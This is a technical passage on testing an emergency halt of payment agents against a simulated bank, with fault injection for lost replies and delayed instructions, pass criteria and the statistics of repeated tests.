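Halting an agent at random moments is a poor way to test a halt that falls between a bank's commit and its reply. Suppose the agent makes one payment every ten seconds and that gap lasts 50 milliseconds. A random halt lands in the gap once in 200 attempts on average, so 300 random halts have about a 22% chance of all missing it. The tester should instead have the simulated bank trigger the halt as soon as it commits the payment.

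### One test from order to result

The simulated bank executes or discards each instruction within 120 seconds of sending, and shows completed payments in its list within another 60. The accountant signs the halt order at 14:00:00. The test passes only if it meets all these conditions:

- The gateway releases no payment after 14:00:05.
- No payment commits after 14:02:05, which allows the full 120 seconds for the last instruction.
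- By 14:05:00, the controller's record matches the bank's for every payment, with no unknown outcomes.
- All 12 agents' tasks can continue from saved copies, and no invoice is paid twice after the restart.
- The payroll program, which uses the same gateway, keeps paying salaries on time.

The tester injects two faults. Agent 7's payment commits at 13:59:58, but the reply is lost. Agent 9 sends a payment instruction at 13:59:59, and the network holds it for 90 seconds. The gateway closes at 14:00:03. The delayed payment commits at 14:01:29, so the time to the last external effect is 89 seconds, within the 125-second limit.

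Suppose the controller checks the bank's list at 14:01:00 and finds agent 7's payment but not agent 9's. If it records agent 9's invoice as unpaid, the test fails, because the payment will still commit and the restarted agent may pay again. A correct controller records the outcome as unknown until 14:02:59, 180 seconds after the instruction was sent. It then finds and records the payment, and the test passes if the other conditions hold.

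A real bank may not guarantee any time limit. The criterion should then allow an unknown outcome, provided that it is recorded as unknown, the agent cannot repeat the payment and a named person has to follow it up. Otherwise, a controller could pass the test by guessing the outcome.

One successful test is weak evidence, so the company should automate the test and repeat it. If it runs 50 tests at each of the six stages and all 300 succeed, the failure rate for that mix of tests is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence). The failure rate at any single stage could still be almost 6%, because each stage was tested only 50 times.
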